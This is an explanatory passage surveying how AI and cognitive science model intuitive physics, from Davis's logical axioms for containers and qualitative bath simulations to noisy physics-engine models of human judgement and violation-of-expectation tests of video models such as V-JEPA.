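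An early example of the second approach is a proof about a die released inside a steep funnel. In *A logical framework for commonsense predictions of solid object behaviour*, Davis predicts that it will come out of the bottom, as follows:

1. The die can leave the funnel only through the top or the bottom.
2. It starts from rest below the top, so it does not have enough energy to climb out.
3. It cannot come to rest inside, because the sides are steep and it is small enough to fit through the hole.
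4. It cannot keep moving inside for ever, because it gradually loses its energy.

The argument does not depend on how the die bounces. Predicting which face will end up on top would require tracing every collision, and a tiny change in the die's shape could alter the result. The prediction that the die will fall through still holds after such a change. The argument does not extend to two dice in the funnel, because one might knock the other out of the top. It also relies on total mechanical energy, a concept that Davis admits has no everyday counterpart. He used Newton's mechanics because it is very hard to devise an alternative that is consistent, powerful and free of absurd consequences.

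Davis acknowledged that microworlds are hard to combine. In one of his microworlds, a string is a flexible tube with a round cross-section, and in another, a blade gradually removes material from whatever it cuts. A half-cut string has a notch in it, so it no longer counts as a string under the first theory. He also acknowledged that researchers can keep inventing microworlds indefinitely, with little guidance on which are worth developing. A program that could reason only about cutting would be of little use. For everyday reasoning, Davis suspected that the final goal should still be something like Hayes's single theory.

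### Proving that a ball stays in its box

The clearest argument for writing naive physics as logic is that one can prove a lot from very little information. Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue built a theory of boxes, bowls and lids to demonstrate this in *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*.

Here is a simplified part of it for an open container, such as a bowl of apples. Let $\mathrm{Place}(t,x)$ be the region object $x$ fills at time $t$, and let $\mathrm{Hollow}(t,b)$ be the space inside container $b$. $\mathrm{In}(t,x,b)$ means all of $x$ is in that space.

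$$\text{(1)}\quad x \neq y \;\rightarrow\; \neg\,\mathrm{Overlap}(\mathrm{Place}(t,x),\,\mathrm{Place}(t,y))$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad \mathrm{MovesContinuously}(x)$$

$$\text{(3)}\quad \mathrm{MuchSmaller}(\mathrm{Place}(t,b),\,\mathrm{Place}(t,x)) \;\rightarrow\; \neg\,\mathrm{In}(t,x,b)$$

$$\text{(4)}\quad \mathrm{Upright}(t_1,t_2,b) \land \mathrm{In}(t_1,x,b) \land \neg\,\mathrm{In}(t_2,x,b) \;\rightarrow\; \exists t\,\exists y\,[\,t_1<t<t_2 \land \mathrm{Grasp}(t,y) \land \mathrm{Overlap}(\mathrm{Place}(t,y),\,\mathrm{Hollow}(t,b))\,]$$

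The first axiom rules out two different objects occupying the same space. The second rules out objects jumping from one place to another, and the third rules out a container holding something much bigger than itself. The fourth applies when an object was in the bowl at one time and is out of it later, although the bowl stayed upright and large enough for its contents throughout. It requires that at some moment in between, someone was holding a thing at least partly inside the bowl, such as the apple or a spoon used to scoop it out. So if nobody reaches in, the apples are still in the bowl when it arrives in the next room. The rule has exceptions, such as a bowl that someone jerks violently, but Davis and colleagues consider it a good one for carrying solid objects.

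A closed box needs neither gravity nor the fourth axiom. Suppose a ball is sealed in a rigid box, and someone carries the box to another room. To prove that the ball goes too, we need the first two axioms and two more:

- (5) A cavity in a rigid object lasts as long as the object and travels with it.
- (6) If something passes from inside such a cavity to outside it, continuously and in one piece, then at some moment it overlaps the object around the cavity.

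The proof is by contradiction. At the start, the ball is in a cavity of the box. By (5), that cavity still exists when the box reaches the other room, and has moved there with it. Suppose the ball is now outside the cavity. By (2) it got there continuously, so by (6) it overlapped the box at some point on the way. But the ball and the box are different objects, so by (1) they never overlap. The ball must therefore still be in the cavity, which is now in the other room.

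This proof relies on assumptions that are not stated in the story. The box has to be rigid, because a cardboard one might burst. The ball has to be an object that lasts, since nothing in this theory comes into existence, disappears or breaks apart. It must not soak through the walls, as water soaks through a paper bag. The two times have to belong to the same course of events, because the theory lets time branch to represent the agent's choices. But the proof does not depend on the ball's size, weight or material. The same argument shows that sand stays in a closed can when someone shakes it, with no need to track individual grains as a simulation would.

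The proof also works in other directions. If the ball was in the box and now is not, the box was not rigid. If the box is rigid and the ball is not in it now, the ball was not sealed in it earlier. As long as the premises are true, nothing the robot learns later can invalidate the proof, even if it learns that the box contains fifty other objects. In McCarthy's circumscription, by contrast, a new fact can remove an old conclusion. But the uncertainty now lies in the premises, since something still has to establish that this particular box is closed and will not burst.

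The full theory has 72 axioms and 78 definitions. The proof that an agent can put a small object into an open container and withdraw its hand takes about 300 steps, most of which establish that other things stay as they were. The frame problem evidently remains, even though the theory uses histories. Checking the proofs by computer took months and revealed about half a dozen mistakes in the axioms.

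Davis and colleagues observe that every axiom in the theory is true of a world with one agent, no places and no times, because none of the axioms requires a time to exist. This supports McCarthy's doubts about density, since having many axioms does not guarantee that the symbols mean what their author intended. Davis and colleagues had to construct sensible worlds for their examples separately to show that the axioms were true of those as well.

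### A bath with the tap on and the plug out

The container proofs are mostly about what stays the same. To handle quantities that rise and fall, AI researchers in the 1980s developed qualitative reasoning, which replaces numbers with directions of change and comparisons such as "less than full".

Kenneth Forbus's qualitative process theory attributes gradual change to processes. Davis explains it with a tap and a leaky bucket, and a bath works in the same way. Filling is a process with preconditions: the tap must be on and the bath not yet full. It continues for as long as they hold. While it is active it has a direct influence on the volume of water, which means that it contributes a term to the volume's rate of change. Draining contributes another term, with the opposite sign. If $V$ is the volume, then

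$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}.$$

An indirect influence links two quantities that change together. More water in the bath means deeper water, and deeper water drains faster. Forbus also distinguishes actions from events. An agent can choose an action, such as turning on the tap, but an event must happen once its conditions hold, as when a weak bucket loses its bottom as soon as it is half full.

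The program has only the signs of the influences. If just the tap is running, the volume rises, and if just the drain is open, it falls. When both are open, the program has to add a positive influence to a negative one, and the result could be positive, negative or zero.

Benjamin Kuipers's QSIM, published in 1986, simulates how a system described by qualitative equations changes over time. It gives each quantity a few landmark values, such as "empty" and "full" for the amount of water in a bath. It records whether the quantity is at a landmark or between two of them, and whether it is rising, steady or falling.

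| | Volume | Outflow | Inflow minus outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Empty, rising | Zero, rising | Equal to the inflow, falling |
| Soon afterwards | Between empty and full, rising | Above zero, rising | Between zero and the inflow, falling |

Two quantities are now approaching landmarks. The volume is rising towards "full", and the difference between inflow and outflow is falling towards zero. The description doesn't determine which will reach its landmark first, so QSIM returns three futures. The water may settle below the rim, reach the rim while still rising and overflow, or settle exactly at the rim.

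A numerical example shows why all three futures belong in the answer. Suppose the bath holds 200 litres, the tap delivers 12 litres a minute, and the drain removes water at a rate proportional to the amount in the bath. If that rate is 10% of the volume per minute, the water settles at 120 litres, where inflow and outflow are equal. At 6% it settles at exactly 200 litres. At 5% it would settle at 240 litres, more than the bath can hold, so it overflows after about 36 minutes. All three baths fit the same qualitative description, so a program that returned only one future would be wrong about some of them. A little more qualitative information can be enough to decide between the futures without using numbers. If the program learns that a full bath would drain faster than the tap runs, only the first future remains.

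The prediction "it may overflow" is useful for a robot running a bath, because it is a reason to come back and check, but less useful for a robot pouring a drink, which has to stop at the right moment. The number of predicted futures also grows quickly. Ten separate baths with three possible outcomes each have 59,049 combinations. Every real behaviour corresponds to some path through the graph of states that Forbus's program produces, but Davis notes that the graph often also contains paths that are physically impossible.

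### Shape, scale and perception

These methods have been most successful with machines. The parts of a gear train can move in so few ways that a program can calculate every position they can take without overlapping, then work out how turning one gear moves the others. But the most common technique starts from exact descriptions of the parts, while people reason about everyday objects without measurements. Everyday objects also have more complicated shapes and more freedom to move.

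Shape may be the hardest part to write down. Most people can see that a small bump on the thread of a screw is likely to cause more trouble than a small pit, but few could describe a screw well enough for that conclusion to follow from the description. McCarthy asked how far people can reason about shape in words, without the object in front of them. The container theory leaves "open container" undefined because it lacks the geometry to define it, so someone has to tell the program which objects are open containers.

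A robot must work out for itself that an apple is in a bowl before it can apply the axioms. The axioms do not help it find the apple and the bowl in a camera image or notice that the bowl is cracked. Logical naive physics therefore needs a separate perceptual system to supply its premises, and if that system makes a mistake, a valid proof can reach a false conclusion.

Another obstacle is the amount that must be written. In 2006 Davis estimated that an ordinary person knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of physical categories and phenomena, and that researchers had studied fewer than a dozen physical domains in any depth. In 2017 he judged that time was the only area of common sense whose representation was close to solved, and that the work remained mostly theoretical. The container theory took about three person-months to write. Davis and colleagues estimate that 200,000 axioms would take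 250 person-years at a similar pace, although their own figures imply closer to 330. They consider this feasible but admit that nobody knows how much of common sense that many axioms would cover.

That estimate assumes that experts write every axiom by hand. But a language model wrote and tested its own programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games, so explicit models of a small world no longer have to come from human experts. In those games, a wrong rule soon produces a visible error because the squares of the grid have exact positions. Rules about bowls and spilled coffee are harder to test this way, because the robot must first work out from its camera what happened.

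## Physical judgement as noisy simulation

A qualitative description of a bath with the tap on and the plug out allows three outcomes but doesn't show which is most likely. A program can estimate how likely each one is, even from rough numbers. It picks plausible values for the flow from the tap and the size of the drain, calculates what would happen, repeats this with new values, and counts how often the bath overflows. Some psychologists think people judge physical scenes in much the same way.

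The idea that the mind runs small working models of the world goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, turned it into a program whose predictions they could compare with people's answers. They proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in video games. Ullman, Battaglia and two colleagues extended this comparison in a 2017 article.

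### From a picture to a probability

A physics engine takes a complete description of a scene, calculates what the scene will be like a moment later, and repeats. Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, give the example of a falling ball. If $x$ is its height, $v$ its upward velocity, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $\Delta$ the time step, then

$$x(t+\Delta) = x(t) + \Delta\,v(t), \qquad v(t+\Delta) = v(t) - \Delta\,g.$$

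In a simulation with time steps of a tenth of a second, a ball dropped from one metre reaches the floor just after half a second. A real ball takes about 0.45 seconds. Shorter steps make the result more accurate but require more computation.

An engine on its own gives one future for each scene. People see only roughly where things are, so Battaglia and colleagues added uncertainty:

1. Estimate the position, shape and mass of each object.
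2. Shift each object by a random error, and add a small random push to stand for a breeze or a bump.
3. Run the engine and note what happens.
4. Repeat with new errors and pushes, and report the average outcome.

Let $I$ be the image, $s$ a possible scene, $f$ a possible set of pushes, and $\mathrm{sim}(s,f)$ what the engine calculates from them. Let $\mathbf{1}_E$ equal 1 if event $E$ happens in that simulation and 0 if it does not. The judged probability of $E$ is

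$$P(E \mid I) = \int \mathbf{1}_E\big(\mathrm{sim}(s,f)\big)\,p(s,f \mid I)\,ds\,df \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}_E\big(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,f_i)\big).$$

The sum on the right is the fraction of $N$ simulations in which $E$ happened.

Suppose a block overhangs the edge of a shelf, with its centre of mass 1 cm inside the edge. The block is stable. An observer perceives its position with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 2 cm. Ignoring pushes, a simulated block falls whenever the error moves it more than 1 cm outwards, which is half a standard deviation. If $\Phi$ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution,

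$$P(\text{fall}) = 1 - \Phi(0.5) \approx 0.31.$$

The observer therefore gives a stable block a 31% chance of falling. If the centre of mass were 4 cm inside the edge, the chance would be about 2%. The chance of a simulated fall also grows with the number of joints. A column of ten blocks has nine joints, and if each had a 31% chance of failing and the errors were independent, the column would fall in 96% of simulations even though it was stable.

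### Towers of ten blocks

In the first experiment by Battaglia and colleagues, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten randomly stacked blocks, each tower six times, and rated on a seven-point scale whether it would fall. After each answer they saw what the tower did in a simulation without noise. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the noisy model's predictions but at only 0.64 with the noiseless simulation's. Their answers were correct about 66% of the time. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but the noisy model predicted that it would almost certainly fall, and people rated it among the least stable in the set.

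The model matched the ratings best with a position error of about 20% of the length of a block's shorter side and pushes about as strong as a light tap. These values were chosen to match the ratings, so the later experiments are a better test. In those experiments, the researchers kept the position error fixed and changed the question, the weights of the blocks or the scene. The table shows how closely the full model and a version with one ingredient removed correlate with people's answers.

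| Question | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 without uncertainty |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 without uncertainty |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.80 | 0.63 with equal weights |
| Which way, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.78 | 0.41 with equal weights |
| Which colour of block falls off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 ignoring obstacles on the table |
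| The same, with the direction of the bump shown | 0.86 | 0.64 ignoring obstacles on the table |

The second experiment and the bumped-table experiment had only ten participants each, but each person judged many scenes. A separate group of ten rated the original towers without feedback, and their average ratings were nearly the same as the original participants' (a correlation of 0.95), so the original participants had not simply learned the answers during the experiment. The weakest comparison came when an arrow showed the direction of the bump. A model that ignored the arrow still had a correlation of 0.82 with people's judgements, which was not significantly worse than the 0.86 for the model that used it.

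Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from visible features, such as the tower's height, without simulation. These predictions fitted worse than the simulation model's in every experiment. This is good evidence against simple rules like "tall towers fall", but it doesn't rule out that a network trained on many scenes could match people without a physics engine.

Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's ratings that one judgement involves between three and seven simulations. If people averaged over hundreds, they would give almost the same rating each time they saw a tower. With five simulations of the block on the shelf, there is a 16% chance that it falls in none of them, so the same person might call it safe on one occasion and risky on the next.

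The experiments measured how closely the model's judgements matched people's, so the best-fitting noise level was the one closest to human uncertainty. A robot stacking plates should instead set the noise to match its own camera's error, unless it has to predict what a bystander expects.

### Engineers' shortcuts and human illusions

Game designers need scenes that look right and run fast, so they take shortcuts. According to *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026), an advanced game engine may draw an object with a fine mesh but use a rougher shape to calculate its collisions. If people do the same, they should misjudge objects with hollows, for example by expecting a small ball to bounce off the gap in a horseshoe. In a related finding, Battaglia and colleagues report that people mispredict how objects with hollows or notches will move, and that an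 engine makes similar errors when it estimates an object's distribution of mass from a simplified shape.

Noise explains the appeal of stone balancing, in which an artist stacks rocks on very small points of contact. The rocks are balanced, but nearly every slightly different arrangement would collapse, so nearly all of a viewer's noisy simulations end in collapse. Adding noise can also correct a physics engine's predictions. Davis and Marcus cite a comparison of seven engines, all of which predicted that three spheres dropped exactly on top of one another would stack. Small random errors in the starting positions would have made the simulated spheres roll off, as real ones do.

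An even cruder engine can still predict human reactions. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) discusses a 2011 study in which twelve-month-olds watched objects bounce around in a container with holes. A screen then hid the inside, and one object came out. The infants looked longer when the outcome was less probable. The model used to calculate the probabilities had each object move at random until it reached a hole, which is a poor description of how a bouncing object moves.

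Other errors are harder for the theory to explain. In 2020 Ludwin-Peery and colleagues reported a conjunction fallacy in physical judgement, in which people rate two events together as more likely than one of them. Averaging over simulations cannot produce this error systematically, because any run that includes both events includes each of them. Bass, Ullman and colleagues replied in 2021 that people simulate only the part of a scene that seems relevant. If people consider more objects when asked about two events than when asked about one, they are running different simulations, and the answers need not agree. The reply is plausible, but the theory then also needs an account of what people leave out.

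### Eels, suitcases and starlight

Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate, but they argue that simulation cannot explain much of what people get right and would be too accurate to produce many of their errors.

Some of their examples provide too little information for a simulation. Suppose you lock a shirt in a suitcase and check it in for a flight to Chicago. The airline loses the suitcase, and three days later it turns up in Dallas, battered but still locked. You can be sure the shirt is inside, although you have no idea what happened to the suitcase. Similarly, you know that an eel in a closed tank will stay there, even if you don't know how eels swim. You could sample many imaginary ways of swimming and check that none gets the eel out, but it is hard to believe that anyone does this. Both conclusions follow in a few steps from the container axioms described earlier.

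Sampling also has trouble with rare events. Suppose a tool is balanced precariously on a scaffold above you. If it would hit you in one simulation out of a hundred and you run seven, you have a 93% chance of seeing no danger. If you see a nut on a bolt but not the threads, you still know that removing the nut will take more than half a turn and probably fewer than 50. But a program that samples shapes for the nut and the bolt separately will never produce a pair that fits. It needs a way to generate matching pairs, which requires prior knowledge of how nuts and bolts work.

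Long stretches of time are also hard to simulate. A bullet may hit a soldier in about a thousandth of a second and then stay in his body for 70 years. Anyone can work out that closing their eyes will hide the North Star, whose light has been travelling for more than 400 years. To simulate this with time steps short enough to register the light hitting an eyelid, an engine would need more than $10^{20}$ steps, nearly all spent moving light through empty space. A programmer can make the engine skip to the moments that matter, but the programmer then does most of the reasoning by choosing them.

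These examples show that simulation cannot account for all of naive physics, but people may still use it to judge falling towers, where the scene is in view and the fall takes only seconds. Davis and Marcus also give cases in which simulation would be feasible but people seem not to use it. In a 2013 study, people watched a ball bounce around a table and guessed whether it would reach a red or a green target first. A noisy simulation usually matched their guesses. But when the ball had to pass one target to reach the other, people knew the answer much sooner than the simulation predicted, apparently because they had noticed that only one outcome was possible.

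People can accurately place a bucket to catch the bob of a pendulum whose string is cut in mid-swing, but they do very badly when asked to draw the bob's path, much as they do with the ball leaving a spiral tube. A defender of simulation can say that the bucket task engages the engine and the drawing task engages something else. Davis and Marcus object that the theory then makes no general predictions until someone specifies in advance which tasks engage the engine. They add that people make basic errors about balance beams, although a balance beam is just a simple tower of blocks. The balance beam objection seems to me the most damaging, because it concerns the same physics as the tower experiments.

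An older experiment suggests that people can switch between simulating a physical event and judging it in some other way. Participants judged which of two glasses must be tilted further before water pours out. The glasses were equally tall and filled to the same level, but one was narrower. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong, while people who imagined tilting them did much better.

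The two sides' positions overlap. Battaglia and colleagues found signs that people fall back on rules of thumb when simulation would take too long or need too much precision, and Davis and Marcus accept that a hybrid account is possible. Ullman reports that several current accounts combine simulation and rules, with the choice depending on context, though researchers have reached no consensus. They still disagree about how often people simulate and how they decide to.

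A robot's designer faces a similar choice, and also the practical problem that a simulation engine can predict only what someone has modelled. Davis and Marcus point out that good models are hard to find even for ordinary kitchen cutting tools. People manage with incomplete knowledge. A cook who can't explain why eggs set when heated still knows that they will fall out of an upturned pan and that blue ink would probably turn them blue.

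### Simulating only part of a scene

A cluttered kitchen contains far more objects than anyone can keep in mind, so critics have doubted that people simulate it. One reply is that people leave out the objects that don't matter, but finding out exactly which ones matter would require simulating the scene with all of them, which would save no work.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a way to simulate a scene without first representing all of it. Their model of a ball falling through obstacles begins with only the ball and the floor in memory. It moves the ball a short way, checks the real scene around the ball's simulated position, adds any obstacle it finds there, and repeats. Obstacles that have not mattered for a while may drop out of memory. The model never processes objects far from the ball's path, so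 it needs no step for deciding whether to ignore them.

To test this, the researchers showed 220 people a ball above an array of obstacles and asked where it would land. On a third of the trials, they then showed one obstacle in its original position and in a slightly shifted one, and asked which was correct. If people store obstacles only when the imagined ball reaches them, they should remember those obstacles best. The model's predictions correlated at 0.87 with how often people remembered each obstacle. A rival model, which keeps the objects that most improve the final prediction, did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.82.

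A second experiment tested the just-in-time model against its rival. Some obstacles lay in the ball's path but made no difference to which of five buckets it fell into. Others made a large difference, but the ball hit them in only about half of the noisy simulations. People remembered the obstacles in the path better. With its settings unchanged, the just-in-time model correlated with memory at 0.84, and the rival at −0.65. This is better evidence for simulation than a correct prediction would be, because a person who reached the answer without simulating the path would have no reason to remember an obstacle that did not affect it.

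Chen and colleagues present their results as a reply to Davis and Marcus. The results answer the objection that real scenes are too complicated, but they do not help with the suitcase example, because the model needs visual access to the scene. The researchers also acknowledge that their scenes were static apart from one moving object and had few relevant obstacles.

The restriction to one moving object may matter, because *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025) concludes that people can probably move only one imagined object at a time. An earlier version, *The capacity limits of mental simulation*, describes nine experiments in which 313 people watched objects move and then imagined the motion continuing. Their estimates were close to the truth with one object. With two, they seemed to imagine moving first one and then the other, and strong cues that the objects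 belonged together reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

This result is hard to reconcile with the tower model, which moves all ten blocks at once. The model must do this because a shift at one end of a tower changes the forces at the other. Perhaps people treat several blocks as one lump, or simulate only until something starts to slip. Either would be enough to answer "Will it fall?", but people would then be much worse than the model at predicting where each block ends up.

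### What brain scans add

Very different calculations can give the same answer about a tower, so researchers have also looked for a physics engine in the brain. They have found a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that they call the physics network. *Precise functional connections between the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and areas recruited for physical inference* notes that these regions are more active during physical prediction than during other tasks of equal difficulty. Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher (2025) scanned 20 people and found that the network is distinct from a neighbouring one that supports difficult thinking of every kind (*Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain*).

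Activity in these brain regions carries information that a physics engine would need. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, scanned people as they watched videos that revealed how heavy objects were. They could read mass from the activity even when the material, friction and type of event changed. Pramod, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2024) report that the same regions also represent whether two objects are touching and predict whether they will touch.

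None of this requires a physics engine, since someone who relied on the rule that heavy blocks topple light ones would also need to represent mass. Ullman defines simulation more strictly, requiring the steps between the start and the end to correspond to states that the world would pass through. Rotating an object by rearranging a table of its coordinates does not count, because the half-rearranged table does not describe a half-turned object. The best evidence would therefore be brain activity that follows an object through its intermediate positions. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* looks for this in monkeys and reports frontal activity that tracks objects as they move, though tracking an object is much simpler than predicting how ten blocks will fall.

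The network's function is also uncertain. Fischer and Mahon (2022) suggest that it predicts how a person's own actions will change the world, since the same regions are involved in planning movements and handling tools. On that view, judging a tower's stability from across the room relies on a system for planning actions such as stacking one. Damage to these regions can impair mechanical reasoning, but it tends to impair skilled movement too. The Vision Sciences Society's *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines* (2026) still listed as an open question whether people need these regions to reason about physical events.

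Researchers also disagree about whether people have to picture a scene to simulate it. A game engine calculates where objects are separately from drawing them, and Ullman proposes that the mind does too, so a person could work out where a ball will land without picturing it. *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (2025) argues that the two processes are less separate than Ullman proposes. Some imaging results support this objection. *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network* cites studies in which early visual areas responded to inferred events much as they do to seen ones.

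## Learning physical expectations from video

A video model is a network that learns to predict or generate video. It doesn't need people to write axioms, as a logical theory of containers does, or to describe the objects in a scene, as a physics engine does. No one programs in the rules that objects are solid and that unsupported things fall. Researchers use the violation-of-expectation test to find out whether the network learns anything like naive physics from video.

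### Predicting what is hidden

Engineers train many video models by hiding part of a clip, having the network guess it, and adjusting the network to reduce the error, over a huge number of clips. Suppose a ball rolls behind a sofa and the hidden part shows it coming out. A network that keeps track of the ball will guess better than one that doesn't, so this training could in principle teach a network that objects still exist when they are out of sight.

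VideoMAE predicts the colour of every hidden pixel in a video, while Meta's V-JEPA predicts more abstract features. Its encoder turns each small patch of video into a list of numbers, the patch's features, and its predictor uses the features of the visible patches to predict those of the hidden ones. In a street scene, for example, V-JEPA can keep track of the cars without having to reproduce the leaves on the trees (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every patch the same features. To discourage this, training takes the correct answers from a second encoder, which is a slowly changing average of the first.

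Many video generators are diffusion models, which learn to recover original clips from copies with random noise added. To make a new clip, they start from pure noise and remove it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt or a first frame.

### From prediction error to surprise

A trained predictor can take the violation-of-expectation test without learning anything further. The experimenter shows it the start of a clip, lets it predict the features of what follows, and compares them with the features of what actually follows. If $\hat z_i$ is the predicted value of feature $i$, $z_i$ the actual value and $N$ the number of features, the average error is

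$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat z_i - z_i|.$$

The surprise score for a matched pair of clips is the difference between their errors:

$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}.$$

The pair counts as correct if $S$ is positive. "Surprise" here is only a name for prediction error.

For example, a ball might roll behind a screen from the left, then come out on the right in the possible clip but never come out in the impossible one. Imagine a simplified feature that is 1 when a patch shows a ball and 0 when it shows bare floor, though real features rarely have such a clear meaning. If the model predicts 0.8 for the patch to the right of the screen, its error is 0.2 in the possible clip, where the ball appears, and 0.8 in the impossible one, where it does not. The surprise score is therefore 0.6, and the model gets the pair right.

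A model that had lost track of the ball might predict 0.1 instead. Its errors would be 0.9 for the possible clip and 0.1 for the impossible one, giving a score of −0.8. Random guessing gets half of all pairs right on average.

### V-JEPA on an easy test and a hard one

*IntPhys 2019* introduced matched videos for testing physical expectations, with simple computer-generated scenes in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place behind a screen. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) report in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs, without having trained on the test's videos. According to TechTalks' *How AI learns intuitive physics from watching videos* (2025), the pixel-predicting model VideoMAEv2 and two models that answer questions about video in text, Qwen2-VL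 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored much closer to chance.

Garrido and colleagues concluded that predicting features is enough for a network to acquire an understanding of intuitive physics, with no built-in notion of an object. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod question this conclusion in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*. An object that jumps across the screen breaks a law of physics, but it also breaks the low-level visual pattern that things in videos move smoothly, so a network could react to the jump without representing any object. Critics of infant looking-time studies have raised much the same problem.

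Bordes and colleagues at Meta, including Garrido, then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (2025). It covers permanence and solidity, as in the drawbridge test, as well as immutability (objects do not change their properties) and continuity (they move along unbroken paths). The scenes are photorealistic, with moving shadows, clutter and, in some clips, a moving camera. The main set has 253 scenes of four clips each, two possible and two impossible. Within a scene, the same ending can be possible with one arrangement of screens and impossible with another, so preferring certain endings does not help a model.

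People classify 96.4% of these clips correctly. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) collects published results in which V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, Gemini 2.5 scored 55.6% and GPT-4o scored 53.8%. The two language models are now several generations old, but V-JEPA 2 is the direct successor of the model that had nearly solved the easy test. Its score, only a little above chance, suggests that the first V-JEPA had learned something that holds in simple scenes but not in cluttered ones.

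### Whether the surprise is in the right place

The surprise score averages over the whole picture, and the impossible event may occupy only a small part of it. V-JEPA can divide a frame into 196 patches. Suppose a missing ball affects four of them, and the error there is 0.5 higher in the impossible clip. Suppose also that in each of the other 192 patches the error happens to be 0.02 lower, perhaps because a shadow falls differently. The average difference is

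$$\frac{4 \times 0.5 - 192 \times 0.02}{196} \approx -0.009.$$

The model reacts strongly to the missing ball but gets the pair wrong. Conversely, a difference in the background can produce a correct answer.

In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) looked for both kinds of case. They marked the frames and patches where the violation becomes visible, then calculated surprise there and over the whole picture. Many of their clips came from Physical Concepts, a set that Google DeepMind (2022) released to test machines the way psychologists test infants. On 150 of these pairs, one V-JEPA model gave the following results.

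| | Right over the whole picture | Wrong over the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the violation | 47 | 24 |
| Wrong at the violation | 19 | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because this was a small model at an early stage of training and it got fewer than half the pairs right by either measure. The problem is clearer in a second small model, whose accuracy on pairs that tested continuity was about 80% over the whole picture but 54% at the violation. Most of its apparent success therefore came from parts of the picture away from the violation. A much larger V-JEPA, trained on two million internet videos, was more accurate at the violation (73%) than over the whole picture (about 68%).

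Prediction error also depends on how hard something is to predict, whether or not it is possible. An empty floor, for example, is easy to predict even when a ball should be on it. In one IntPhys pair, three models had larger errors at the marked location for the possible clip than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest this happened because a moving object was there only in the possible clip.

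A model can score high on these tests without having learned from video. Internò and colleagues took four networks trained only on still images, showed them videos one frame at a time, and measured how smoothly the features changed from frame to frame. They treated an abrupt change as a sign of an impossible event. Each network alone got between 58.8% and 61.7% of IntPhys 2 pairs right, slightly more than V-JEPA 2. Using the answer from whichever network was most confident on each pair raised the score to 93.3%. If the four networks made their errors independently, at least one would be right on about 98% of pairs, so to reach that score the most confident network would have to be right on almost every pair that any of them got right.

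Internò and colleagues do not claim that these networks represent physics. The smoothness measures give the same result when a film runs backwards, so by these measures coffee that leaps off the floor into a cup would be as plausible as coffee that spills. A future video model that scored 93% on IntPhys 2 might therefore still lack expectations that toddlers have.

### What a baby's camera records

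Infants learn about objects without watching millions of internet videos, so models might learn better from the kind of video that matches what a child sees. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this by training a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model got 50% of IntPhys 2 pairs right, the same as guessing. A VideoMAE model trained on the same footage scored 53%, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%. One version of V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%.

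Xu and Cai tried the same idea with BabyView, a newer collection of about 868 hours of video. By the end of training, their model still scored near 50% on Physical Concepts and in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys. Its responses at the site of the violation grew stronger during training, but not much more accurate.

Su and colleagues suggest that a learner may need information about its own movements as well as pictures. A child who pushes a cup, for example, feels the push and sees the result. Their experiment is consistent with this but gives it little direct support, because they didn't train any model on movements. The 472 hours of footage are also a small sample of what a child sees. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day sees that much in under seven weeks, and may choose where to look. The stronger finding is that a model trained on thousands of times more video did no better on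 this test.

### Information that a probe can read

A low surprise score shows that a model's predictions don't separate possible from impossible clips, but the network may still contain the information needed to separate them. To look for it, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the network's internal activity while the network stays fixed. If a simple probe can separate possible from impossible clips that were not in its training data, the activity carries information about the difference.

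Video generators are awkward to probe because they normally produce clips rather than take in finished ones. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) therefore started from a real test video, worked back step by step to the noise that would have produced it, and recorded the generator's activity along the way. They did this for WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. On IntPhys and a similar test called InfLevel, probes on WAN's activity classified 81.3% of clips correctly when judging each by itself, which is harder than choosing between two. The figure for V-JEPA 2 was 71.4%.

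These generators work on a compressed version of the video, and probes on that version scored 50%. The network must therefore have constructed the information that probes found inside it. Other probes recovered a thrown ball's starting position with nearly perfect accuracy, and its speed with only slightly less in the weakest case.

On IntPhys 2, however, accuracy fell to between about 55% and 68% for every model, whether generator or predictor. Information that was easy to read in simple scenes was again much harder to find in realistic ones.

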